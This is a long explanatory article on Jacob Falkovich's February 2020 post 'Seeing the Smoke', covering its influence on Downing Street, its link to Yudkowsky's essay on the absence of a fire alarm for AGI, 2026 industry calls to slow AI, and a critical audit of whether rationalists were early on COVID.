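# "Seeing the Smoke": early COVID action as a lesson for acting on AI risk

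## What did "Seeing the Smoke" say, and who acted on it?

*Seeing the Smoke* is a blog post by Jacob Falkovich about why people who had heard of COVID were not preparing for it. He published it on 27 February 2020, when outbreaks had begun in Iran and Italy but daily life in the United States and Britain had hardly changed. Falkovich thought most people had all the information they needed but were waiting for somebody else to take the danger seriously first, and he offered to be that person. A year later Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's former chief adviser, credited the post with helping to change minds in Downing Street. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence have since taken the episode as a lesson in acting on a danger before most others accept it, though the post does not discuss AI.

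Falkovich's blog, Putanumonit, deals mostly with statistics, romance and how minds work. He belongs to the rationalist community, which gathers around the forum LessWrong and related blogs to study how to reason and decide better. Many of its members also worry about AI risk. The post went up on LessWrong on 28 February. Falkovich told readers that he was no expert on viral diseases, supply chains or emergency preparation and had no inside information. He claimed only to care a bit less than other people about looking foolish and to trust his own judgment a bit more.

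### The argument

He begins with what COVID might do to a reader: wreck travel plans, sink savings, kill an elderly relative. He then jokes, though he also means it, that being seen to prepare before you have permission would be even worse. So he gives readers permission to look up the symptoms, buy food, soap, medicine and an oxygen monitor, and decide in advance what would make them stay at home. He tells them to do this before reading on, and warns that he will give no further factual reasons for it. Readers who had followed the news could judge the facts for themselves, while those who had been taking their cue from other people now had the example of someone who had staked his reputation on preparing.

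This is a strange way to argue for preparing for a pandemic, but if people aren't preparing because nobody else is, more statistics won't get them to start. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which people usually reported smoke filling a room if they were alone, but usually did not if they were sitting with two calm strangers.

Falkovich's chronology is meant to show the same thing on a larger scale. Scientists identified the virus on 7 January and it had left China by 13 January, while American outlets told their readers to worry about seasonal flu. By 2 February China had 17,000 cases, the World Health Organization had declared a global emergency, and share prices were at a record high. Some rationalists were already stocking up and cancelling large gatherings. On 13 February the news site Vox mocked people in Silicon Valley for worrying. Four days later Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI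 researcher who founded LessWrong, asked on Twitter how markets ought to react to an obvious looming pandemic. Most people who answered thought investors should be panicking, saw that they weren't, and trusted the market over their own judgment. Falkovich believed in efficient markets and had not made an active trade in ten years. He stared at the tweet for a long time, then sold 10% of his stocks and started buying respirators and beans. The stock market fell 7% in the week he published.

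He passes over a second reason people didn't act, which was the belief that others knew better. The people who deferred to the market on 17 February may not have been afraid of looking odd. Prices pool the judgment of many traders with money at stake, so going along with them is usually sensible. A reader in Australia later commented that they had reasoned exactly this way, seeing no cause to worry if the markets weren't worried. Permission helps people who are held back by embarrassment, but someone who thinks the crowd is right needs an argument.

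The post uses a puzzle from a psychologist's test of whether people can override a wrong first answer. A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. It covers half the lake on day 47, though many people answer day 24. On day 44 it covers only a sixteenth. Falkovich then points out that COVID cases outside China were doubling about every five days. At that rate, cases multiply by 64 in 30 days, so 100 cases become 6,400 in a month and about 410,000 in two. Journalists who compared the current COVID count with the yearly toll of flu were therefore comparing a number that might soon be 64 times larger with one that stays roughly the same.

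One reader of the blog objected to this part, noting that Ebola had also grown exponentially for a while and then levelled off. The objection is fair, because a doubling time shows why a small count isn't reassuring but can't be used to predict where the growth will stop. Others disputed his statement that COVID was 20 times as deadly as flu, which he had calculated by dividing a 2% death rate by flu's 0.1%. On the cruise ship Diamond Princess, where the count of infections was unusually complete, 6 of 706 infected people had died, or 0.85%. The reply was that even this rate was 8.5 times the figure for flu.

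Falkovich argues that people are held back by social reality, meaning whatever their peers treat as normal. Viruses belong to physical reality and spread regardless of it. His test for whether someone can tell the two apart is whether they would eat a handful of coffee beans if told it was worth trying, which is odd but harmless. He thinks social pressure can outweigh both money and health. In his account, journalists would rather miss the story of the decade than write something alarmist, traders would pass up billions, and most people he had talked to would not spend the $100 that a month of dry food and disinfectant wipes cost. His only evidence is conversations, headlines and prices. The claim about traders looks the weakest, since a fund can sell quietly without anybody thinking it weird.

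Falkovich ends by submitting his answer "for reality to grade". He wanted to commit himself before everyone learned, in two months, how bad the American outbreak was. He credits rationality with teaching people to see smoke and react, and calls COVID its best exam since Bitcoin. The exam is a loose one, because he named no number of cases and no date by which he would count himself wrong. One commenter also doubted that rationality had taught anyone a skill. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people were much more willing to break with a mistaken group once one other person dissented, and members of the rationalist community have fellow dissenters. On that view, the community had helped Falkovich to dissent in the same way that he was now helping his readers.

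What he had done himself was modest. Apart from selling the stocks, he had laid in a month of necessities so that he could work from home, and had put off booking flights for a trip in April. Had the outbreak fizzled, he would have eaten the beans and booked the flights. He barely makes this point, and it may be the best argument available to him. When precautions are that cheap, even a small chance of a serious epidemic is enough to justify them. (The stock sale is the exception, since a rising market would have cost him money.)

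### Readers

LessWrong's moderators curated the post, selecting it for wider attention. One moderator, Raemon, thought it was on the edge of how "aim-to-persuade" a curated post could be on a forum that prefers authors to explain their reasoning and let readers decide. He accepted it because he had come away with permission to worry if he judged it appropriate, rather than an instruction to do so. He directed people who wanted models and concrete advice to a different thread.

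Several commenters thought it was a bad idea to give the public permission. One, Shmi, expected nearly everyone to be exposed to the virus within a year or two and feared the overreaction more than the disease. Falkovich answered that the economic damage would be real in any case, because firms can cope with 2% of their staff off with flu, but not with 20% ill and the other 80% in quarantine. The forecasting site Metaculus then put the chance that the virus would spread to billions of people at 19%. In the highest-rated comment, Sammy Martin wrote that readers should remember how this felt, since they might one day face similar odds of a dangerously fast AI takeoff.

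Some readers did act on the post. The Australian who had trusted the markets read it the day it came out, began storing food, and some weeks later took a child out of school and told the grandparents that visits would stop for a while. Falkovich counted about 20,000 readers in the first week. He reckoned that if 1% of them avoided catching COVID and passing it on, the four hours he spent writing had probably saved several lives. That assumed 1% comes to 200 infections, which would mean less than one death at the rate of 1 in 500 that commenters were quoting for younger people. Nearly all the lives saved would therefore have to be those of older people whom these readers would otherwise have infected. It is plausible that the post prevented such deaths, but nobody can count how many.

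### Downing Street

Cummings made a larger claim. In March 2021, he tweeted that "Seeing the Smoke" and a post on the blog Slate Star Codex "helped me and some others in no10 realise we were going terribly wrong". Tom Chivers, a journalist who had read and shared "Seeing the Smoke" himself, reported the tweet in UnHerd.

The two posts were not independent warnings, since Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, opened *Coronavirus* by sending readers to Falkovich for the reasons to prepare. He marked his own post as very weakly supported and asked readers not to let it overrule government agencies. Neither author proposed a national lockdown. Alexander quoted a reader's calculation that if 40% of Britain's population caught the virus and 2% of those died, there would be half a million deaths. But by Cummings's account, slides projecting hundreds of thousands of deaths had been circulating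 in Downing Street since mid-February, so the scale of the figure can't have been news to Cummings.

Cummings's fullest account of what he read is his *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry* (2023). In roughly the week from 25 February, he says, the physicist Steve Hsu emailed him to urge aggressive action, he read Falkovich's blog post and then Alexander's, and he followed the biologist George Church and similar people on Twitter. The statement gives each blog post one line. He adds that he was inclined to take the "tech bros" and dissenting scientists more seriously than the press did.

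Cummings did not act on it at once. The official plan then assumed that the virus could only be slowed, not stopped, and that suppressing it would bring a worse wave in winter. When MPs questioned him in May 2021, Cummings said that the western world had "completely failed to see the smoke" in January. He had not told the prime minister on 5 March that the scientific advice was wrong. In the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2021), he says he was torn, because more and more people were telling him that things were going wrong but he was afraid to hit a button marked "Ditch the official plan".

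On 7 March Marc Warner, who ran an AI company and was helping the National Health Service (NHS) with its data, asked Cummings whether he should start thinking about a plan B. The following week the head of the NHS in England presented graphs to Downing Street in which cases peaked in mid-April and exceeded hospital capacity many times over. The government's emergency committee was still using graphs with a peak in June. On the evening of 13 March Cummings and Ben Warner, Marc's brother and the data scientist in the prime minister's office, sketched an alternative plan on a whiteboard, and the next day they presented it to Boris Johnson. BBC News reported in *The private notes and secret documents* (2025) that by 15 March Cummings was messaging Johnson to say that the chief scientific adviser agreed.

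Others were urging the same change or finding the same problem independently. The government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, concluded on 13 March that its data had lagged by five to seven days and that Britain had more cases than the group had thought. The *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) record the group's support for isolating households and shielding the elderly. On 14 March more than 200 scientists at British universities published an open letter calling for stronger measures. On 16 March the emergency committee decided on further action "on the basis of the NHS capacity model", according to minutes in a document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The same day, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9, the modelling study that many press accounts credit with the change of policy.

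Cummings rejects those accounts. He grants that Ferguson's figures helped to persuade others, but says he and his allies had made up their minds before seeing them. The statistician Simon Wood, in *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2023), is unimpressed by this version, in which a handful of brilliant outsiders with no training in epidemiology did the work that the official modellers had not done. Cummings has long argued that governments should listen to outsiders, which gives him a reason to favour a story in which two bloggers beat the experts. He also warns that by 2023 later discussion had overlaid his original memories with new ones. In the passage about the blog posts, he cites no message from the time that mentions either post.

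He probably read the post when he says he did, and it probably made him more willing to listen to dissenters. No one can establish whether Britain would have changed course a day later without it. The NHS graphs and the revised case numbers would have arrived on the same dates, and he doesn't name the "others" in his tweet.

People also disagree about how much the timing of the decision mattered. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimates from modelling that locking down a week before 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Wood infers from the dates of deaths that new infections had almost certainly peaked between 15 and 18 March, before the lockdown began. He thinks that people had already reduced their exposure, the most sociable had caught the virus first and the weather was improving, but he says he has no idea how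 much each contributed.

Falkovich was astonished by the tweet and then uneasy about it. He wrote in 2021 that if he had known Cummings would read the post, he would have done more research and recommended specific policies. He doubted that this would have improved the post, because in late February he knew of no better policy than shutting everything down, including travel, and taking time to think. He did not know whether he deserved the credit, and even a year later he was not confident that locking down in March 2020 had been good for Britain.

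## How does the post's argument relate to Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm"?

Yudkowsky, a fellow rationalist, compared a neglected danger to smoke filling a room before Falkovich did. His October 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with the same 1968 experiment. Both writers think people sit still because they are afraid of looking foolish. Yudkowsky also predicts that nothing will make it socially safe to act before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The experiment is relevant to the claim about embarrassment but has almost no bearing on this prediction.

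### The smoke-filled room

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, and after a few minutes let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported it. Only one of the ten students who each sat with two actors did so, and the actors had been told to ignore the smoke.

In a third version, three students sat together, with no actors. If each had been as likely to report the smoke as a student sitting alone, the chance of all three keeping quiet would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. But all three kept quiet in five of the eight groups. Only one of the 24 students reported the smoke in the first four minutes.

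Falkovich wrote that people will sit in a room filling with smoke for 20 minutes. He was summarising the experiment together with its replications, but the researchers stopped the original after six minutes of smoke, and some of the silent groups might have spoken up later. The study shows that people respond much more slowly when others are present, but not that they would have stayed silent indefinitely.

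Falkovich describes the version of the smoke experiment with calm companions, but the version with three real students matters more for his argument. A student who sees two people ignoring smoke has some reason to think it harmless, but three uneasy students don't. Each tries to look calm while checking the others, sees calm faces, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

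The students may not have been knowingly hiding fear, though. Those who had stayed told the researchers afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all denied having paid attention to the others. Time quoted the researchers as saying both that people find it embarrassing to look overly concerned and that a passive crowd implies there is no emergency. So the presence of others may have changed what the students believed as well as what they were willing to do.

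An earlier experiment by Latané and Darley is harder to explain by embarrassment. People who couldn't see one another overheard a stranger having what sounded like a seizure in another room. Those who thought they were the only listener were much more likely to help, and on average reacted in less than a third of the time the others took. The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes somebody else will go first. *Bystander Apathy*, an older LessWrong post about the same research, lists it as one of the two main causes.

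The general finding has held up, though the average effect is much smaller than the drop from 75% to 10%. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the other bystanders were real participants rather than passive actors, and also weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported by the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of people went to help if they were alone and 6% if they had company. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44% and 40%.

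Fischer and colleagues think people recognise an emergency faster and more clearly when it is dangerous. If so, the presence of other people should discourage action most when a danger is serious but doesn't look it. That fairly describes COVID in mid-February 2020 and AI as Yudkowsky sees it. But these experiments lasted minutes, so their results may not extend to a danger that develops over years.

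A person in trouble also needs only one helper, so a crowd can be safer than a single witness even if each member is less likely to act. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reworked the figures from a 1981 review of more than 50 studies. When bystanders knew about each other but were in separate places, at least one helped 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone. When bystanders could see or talk to each other, groups were less likely on average than individuals to provide help, with no trend by group size.

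One person raising the alarm may be enough in a fire, but a person who stocked up on food for COVID protected hardly anyone else. AI could resemble either case. A few early researchers might be enough if they can solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, which is the work Yudkowsky wanted people to start.

### Why no alarm would come

Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building because of a fire alarm and finding a fire. Smoke under a door is much better evidence of fire, yet people hesitate when they see it and leave when they hear an alarm. He concludes that an alarm's main use is to create common knowledge. Everyone hears it, knows that everyone else hears it, and so on, so nobody loses face by leaving. People who hesitate over smoke believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, but they are really worried about what the others will think.

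He offers readers a way to check this in their own case. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and feels that this is too uncertain to act on, can imagine that everyone else gives the same 50% and agrees on what to do about it. If acting suddenly feels easy, the reader's hesitation wasn't about the date. This is a clever test, but it doesn't quite isolate embarrassment. Universal agreement on a policy would be some evidence that the policy was good, so even a person with no fear of looking foolish might feel better about following it.

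"There's No Fire Alarm" responds to people who said that AGI was too far away for useful work on alignment, and that they would start when it got closer. Yudkowsky borrows the AI researcher Stuart Russell's reply that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would begin thinking about it today. But he spends most of the essay arguing that people who wait for AGI to look close will never see that moment come.

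Inventors themselves have misjudged how near they were to success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether success is near or far. He doesn't claim that things people call distant always turn out to be close, since people have also said "fifty years" and been right.

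Most people are also in a worse position than Fermi to judge how close a breakthrough is, because the first success depends on what the best-informed team knows, while everyone else judges by their own knowledge. Researchers judge difficulty by today's tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go for a single computer science graduate with today's tools to do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks at the time. The most common answer was five years. Researchers at the frontier will always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what has become easy, so it will still feel hard as AGI approaches.

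Yudkowsky doubted that the confident sceptics had any model of progress. At one conference, after a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they gave two tentative answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Scores were then 50 to 60%, and within months a paper reported about 70%.

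Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked a nearly equivalent question about every occupation, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky thinks the researchers had no real estimate and gave answers that sounded respectable. A LessWrong commenter suggested that the second group may have pushed their date back to stay consistent with the dates they had just estimated for several particular occupations. Under either explanation, the answers are not reliable forecasts.

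This supports only the conclusion that nobody should be confident AGI is far away. Yudkowsky says nobody can know whether it is near. To conclude that there will be no alarm, he also needs the premise that people can explain away any achievement short of AGI. The first impressive things AI does will tend to be those whose difficulty we had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, we learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thought the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go was more significant because its methods were more general. But he admitted that anyone could publicly argue otherwise, so it could not serve as an alarm.

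Yudkowsky's argument seems right about single achievements, but it is less convincing about whether people will act. In the same year that Fermi expressed his doubts, other physicists were worried enough about uranium to have Einstein write to Roosevelt. The US government began to act even though the physicists had no agreed sign to point to.

### Standing up first

Falkovich does not name the essay in his post, and the smoke-filled room experiment was familiar enough on LessWrong that he could have found it elsewhere. He mentions Yudkowsky only for the tweet about markets. But his advice addresses a problem that the essay leaves open. Yudkowsky tells readers that the nervous feeling will never go away and that they must act in spite of it, while Falkovich tries to make it go away by acting first.

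Latané and Darley did not test what happens when one person gets up. The nearest evidence is Asch's finding about single dissenters, which suggests that Falkovich's method can work. However, the post gave readers less assurance than an alarm would have. They knew that Falkovich would not laugh at them, but not whether a boss who hadn't read it would.

Official alarms did eventually come for COVID. The World Health Organization's declaration of an emergency had not worried investors, but by late March governments were ordering people to stay at home, and people no longer needed a blog post to feel free to act. Falkovich's readers therefore gained a few weeks over people who waited. If Yudkowsky is right, no such alarm will come for AGI until it is too late to help.

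### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts and the lead author of the survey that Yudkowsky cites, agrees that embarrassment makes people slower to respond to danger, but doubts that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with actors stayed put even though a smoke alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, and left quickly once a fire warden did. When a Woolworths in Manchester caught fire in 1979, ten people died in its restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals. Grace is careful with this example because the alarm may have come too late.

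These cases also count against the common knowledge theory. If I know people sometimes ignore alarms, I can't be sure you will take this one seriously, or that you expect me to. Grace thinks alarms work in several more ordinary ways. They wake people and make an unbearable noise. In a school or dormitory, anyone who stays behind will have to argue with the authorities. An alarm is also evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of smell, so a nervous person can point to it. Most of these features come in degrees, and AI already has some of them. Her example is a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%.

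Her larger objection is that groups often act on a danger without an alarm. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another says yes, a third goes to look, and the concern grows or dies away. She thinks something similar happened with the ozone layer. A few worried people investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Biologists began to worry about recombinant DNA in the same way, and other scientists opposed them until the end. On this view, the absence of an alarm for AGI is no reason to act at once. People should assess the evidence as it comes in, and correct for everyone around them trying to look relaxed.

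Grace is also unsure that people stay in the room because they fear looking frightened. She expects that she would find it just as hard to walk out of a room full of people if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. Leaving may be awkward because it invites the others to follow, and it is painful if they don't. To tell the explanations apart, she suggests imagining that you say "I'm just going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious". If the problem is looking scared, saying this should make leaving harder, but she thinks it would make leaving easier. It is also not obvious that people in groups are the ones making the mistake. People alone might be too jumpy, and the smoke in the experiment was harmless.

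One LessWrong commenter agreed that alarms are rare and argued that this is the problem, because without some way of creating common knowledge, people coordinate badly until after the disaster. The commenter's examples were COVID, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and global warming. Challenger doesn't fit, because engineers warned against the launch and their managers overruled them.

COVID is the better example, because the escalation that Grace describes did happen, but too slowly. Countries had years to deal with the ozone layer but only weeks to deal with COVID. So the disagreement between Grace and Yudkowsky depends a good deal on how fast AI moves compared with the conversation about it. Grace says she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that coordinated action will come too late. Unlike Yudkowsky, she thinks people can improve the process. She points out that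 people build alarms, and that somebody could build one for AI by choosing a measurable threshold in advance and getting an authority to commit to a response.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In his essay, Yudkowsky sketches the last years before AGI. Sceptics would still be saying that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation, and the heads of major AI groups would still be publishing articles against worrying about extinction. AI systems can now write such papers and hold such conversations, and the heads of several leading AI companies have called for a slowdown.

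In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves.

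This gives people social permission to call for a slowdown, even though they have not reached agreement. An engineer at one of these companies who wants AI to slow down is unlikely to look foolish now that more than a thousand colleagues and some of the industry's best-known leaders have publicly said something similar. Yudkowsky allowed that worry might become respectable very late, but he expected the heads of major AI groups to keep dismissing it, and he looks wrong about these companies. Much as Grace's account would suggest, the calls built up over several months, with the employees' letter coming before the executives' statements.

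Yudkowsky's central prediction, that there would be no unmistakable sign that everyone accepts, has held so far. Neither his essay nor "Seeing the Smoke" prepares readers for Sacks's charge, which questioned Amodei's motives rather than accusing him of being timid or strange. More people standing up won't answer that charge if they run the companies that the rules would govern. It has less force against the employees, who were asking for limits on their own work.

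Even those who want to slow down have not settled on what to do. Amodei opposes a general pause, and he had not yet published his plan for legislation when Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him in September. Grace had noticed that a fire is different, because everybody knows to leave. Both the letter and Amodei's plan ask the government to act, which is closer to calling for a fire warden than to walking out of the building.

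## Were Falkovich and the rationalist community early on COVID?

Falkovich began preparing for COVID about a week before American health officials told the public to do so, but he published "Seeing the Smoke" two days after they did. A few other rationalists had raised the alarm in January, along with members of effective altruism (EA), an overlapping movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. These people were ahead of most of the public but not of the specialists, many of whom were telling newspapers by the start of February to expect a pandemic. Comparing them with governments and investors is harder, because officials often gave warnings weeks before acting on them and people are more likely to talk about trades that made money.

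| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January | Matthew Barnett warns on the EA Forum that the outbreak could become a global disaster |
| 2 February | The *New York Times* reports that many leading specialists think a pandemic is likely |
| 13 February | Vox pokes fun at Silicon Valley's worries about the virus |
| 17 February | Yudkowsky's tweet about markets prompts Falkovich to sell some stocks and buy supplies |
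| 19 February | The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, closes at a record high |
| 25 February | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, tells Americans to prepare, and San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine |
| 27 February | Falkovich publishes "Seeing the Smoke" |
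| 11 March | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic |

### The argument over LessWrong's record

Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the rationalist community who writes on the EA Forum, thinks the community's reputation for calling COVID early is a myth. She published her audit of the record in *Yarrow's Quick takes* on 13 December 2025 and turned it into a full post within two days. By her account, shops in several North American cities sold out of face masks in January before anyone had posted about the virus on LessWrong. The first post there was a cautious one by a self-described prepper, who recommended vitamins. Posts expressing serious worry did not appear until the last days of February.

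Her most telling example dates from 25 February. Someone asked on LessWrong when the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area, should cancel one. The top answer, citing the CDC, was to cancel once the virus was spreading in the US and measures such as school closures were starting. That point was still two or three weeks away. San Francisco also declared its emergency on 25 February.

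DirectedEvolution, a more sympathetic reader, came to a similar view of the post itself when reviewing it for LessWrong's retrospective on 2020. The reviewer went through a month of coronavirus coverage in the *New York Times*. The paper ran 85 articles in the first week of February, and the reviewer thought only two of them mattered in hindsight. One reported that specialists expected a pandemic, and the other covered the dispute over whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. In the second week, an opinion piece by a social psychologist told readers to trust the experts rather than try to think more carefully. From 23 to 27 February the paper ran 108 articles, in many of which it admitted that a pandemic was coming, and one podcast linked to advice on protecting your family. DirectedEvolution concluded that Falkovich had been "approximately in step" with the paper and that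 his post was less like seeing smoke than like "seeing the fire and choking on the smoke".

This review covers only one newspaper and relies on a date search that DirectedEvolution admits was unreliable. It also shows that the early coverage was of little use to an ordinary reader, who would have had to pick two articles out of 85 and ignore the conflicting quotations in them. Falkovich told people plainly what to do, even if he may have added little information.

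The replies to Bouchard focused on what she had left out. Linch, an EA Forum member, cited a forecaster's Metaculus comments from 24 January, Barnett's post from 26 January and his own comment from 27 January. Barnett had estimated an over 2% chance that the virus would kill more than 50 million people within a year. COVID killed far fewer people than that in its first year, but Barnett wasn't predicting 50 million deaths. A 2% chance of 50 million deaths amounts to a million expected deaths, which is plenty of reason to pay attention.

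Bouchard answered that anyone could find a few such examples in a large enough group of people. Linch asked why the same objection didn't apply to the single *New York Times* article she had cited. She said she had cited many other things, and he replied that she seemed to pick the evidence that favoured one side and dismiss the rest. Another reader, who called her audit the best available, didn't trust her to be unbiased either. Earlier in 2025, Bouchard had written that she felt repugnance and anger towards the rationalist community. Her dislike is less of a concern for her dates, most of which are easy to check, than for her choice of what to count.

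The bigger problem is that forum posts are a poor record of what people were doing. In spring 2020, DirectedEvolution counted only six posts about COVID up to 20 February, then four or five a day after the 27th. One LessWrong member objected that he had been preparing well before then and had posted nothing. He thought of his preparations as a list of chores, and since he had no private information, he assumed that others could reach the same conclusion if they wanted to. He later regretted assuming that more people were dealing with it. A Vox journalist with friends in the movement looked back through her household's chat server and found that on 6 February they had discussed what they would run out of if they couldn't leave the house for weeks.

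Chat logs are better evidence than memories, but nobody has collected them systematically, and people who did nothing until March have little reason to look for theirs. One participant in a mid-January rationalist forecasting tournament recalled that only one entrant gave COVID more than a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people. Low odds may have been reasonable then, but this recollection suggests that Barnett and the Metaculus forecaster were unusual even among rationalists.

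### Earlier than the public?

In a Morning Consult poll of 24–26 January, 37% of Americans said they were very concerned about the virus spreading in the US. A few days later Ipsos found that 30% of Canadians thought it threatened Canada, though only 16% thought it threatened them and their families. Linch considered these polls much stronger evidence than anything else in the case against the community. There is no matching poll of LessWrong members, so they may have been no more worried than other people in January.

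But telling a pollster that you are concerned takes no effort, and respondents also reported surprisingly high concern about Ebola and Zika. People's actions in February are more informative. Steven Byrnes, a LessWrong reader in Massachusetts, says he knew that his life was about to change weeks before any of his friends or colleagues did, and that they found his insistence on it very weird. A family member told him that schools couldn't possibly shut, days before they did. Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that by 28 February one would have had to be a complete moron not to see what was coming, but says that this described an awful lot of people.

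Similarly, when an academic suggested at a faculty lunch in mid-February that a large physics conference be cancelled, people laughed, and the head of department publicly called the suggestion "fear-mongering". Crowds did not start emptying American supermarkets until about 29 February. Some rationalists were two or three weeks ahead of the crowds, Falkovich was more than a week ahead, and his readers were a day or two ahead. The people who bought up masks in January, and preppers generally, were earlier than most rationalists but have received much less credit.

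### Earlier than governments?

On 25 February the CDC told Americans that disruption to everyday life might be severe and asked them to prepare "with the expectation that this could be bad". Two days later, Falkovich offered readers permission to prepare, which looks odd because the government had just asked them to. He was ahead of the CDC's advice only in that he had already done his own shopping.

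Governments were much slower to act than to warn. The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March, and California ordered people to stay at home nearly a week later. Ben West, an EA Forum member, remembers the delay because his girlfriend worked for the state's public health department. He told her he couldn't see her any more because her office was still exposing her to the virus. West thinks rationalists were unusually willing to act on a small chance of a pandemic, but that they were not, as is usually claimed, the first to suggest there might be one.

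That is a better claim, and it fits Falkovich's behaviour in mid-February. Acting before a government is also easier than it sounds, because a blogger can buy a month of beans without worrying about the panic and shortages that an official might cause by telling a country to stock up. The fact that Cummings credited the post doesn't show that Falkovich was first, because Cummings happened to read rationalist blogs and could not have credited a prepper forum he never looked at.

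### Earlier than specialists?

Falkovich and the rationalist community were not early on COVID. In the *New York Times* report of 2 February, Thomas Frieden, a former director of the CDC, said it was "increasingly unlikely" that anyone could contain the virus. Three days before "Seeing the Smoke" appeared, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm and a co-author made that case in the *Times*. CIDRAP (2020), the infectious disease centre that Osterholm directs at the University of Minnesota, reproduced a passage in which they wrote that the virus seemed to spread through the air, and that people could pass it on before they had symptoms or without ever having any. Readers could infer from this that isolating sick people would not be enough.

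Specialists disagreed, so an outsider had to decide which of them to believe. Not all of the EA movement's own specialists were quick, either. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher with a strong record as a forecaster, had been pushing for better pandemic preparation for years. In *A Personal Interim COVID-19 Postmortem*, he lists things he got wrong about the virus and says that on most platforms he wasn't forecasting specific pandemic questions until at least mid-March.

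### Earlier than the markets?

DirectedEvolution's review gives the wrong dates for the crash, putting the S&P 500's peak on 9 February and its bottom on 15 March, which were both Sundays. The review's percentages match weekly closing prices, so the dates probably come from a chart that labels each week by its first day. By daily closing prices, the index peaked at 3,386 on 19 February. It was 12% lower when Falkovich published, and it hit bottom at 2,237 on 23 March, 34% below the peak.

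Falkovich sold before the crash started, so his timing looks better than it does in the review, which dates the sale to 17 February, "very early in the crash". American exchanges were closed that Monday for a public holiday, so the sale probably went through on the 18th, one day before the record high.

Falkovich sold only 10% of his stocks, though. If he had bought them back at the very bottom, he would have saved about 3.4% of the value of his holdings. The index had recovered by mid-August, so he would have gained nothing by waiting until then to buy back in. DirectedEvolution didn't know when he had bought back in, but still thought the sale was a convincing case of beating the market through better judgment. It is some evidence of that, because Falkovich's reason for selling turned out to be correct. But one successful trade could also be luck, and he can't have been very sure, since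 he kept 90% of his stocks.

Some people did far better. West says that Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong member, made 700% by betting that COVID would be a big deal. Dai's comments on LessWrong about his strategy came after prices had begun to drop, and were not easy to profit from. One reader sold on the Thursday after seeing them, bought back on the Monday following a brief rally, and made about 3%. Nobody has counted the rationalists who bet on a crash and lost money, or those who meant to bet and didn't. (One man in Berlin was ready to, until his bank told him he would have to telephone to unlock his account.)

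Investors may not have been slow. DirectedEvolution at first thought they were, then found a daily table of cases showing that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each had ten or more new cases. Stocks first fell sharply on the next trading day. On this reading, investors were waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading between countries and sold as soon as they saw it.

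The trouble with this defence is that share prices are supposed to reflect chances as well as confirmed facts. If investors in mid-February had seen a one in five chance of a pandemic that would cut share prices by 30%, prices should already have been about 6% lower than they would otherwise have been. They may have been, but nobody knows how high the index would have gone without the virus. The safest conclusion is that Falkovich and some others acted a few days before the market moved, while most of the discussion on LessWrong came about a week after the market moved.

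### How good was the advice?

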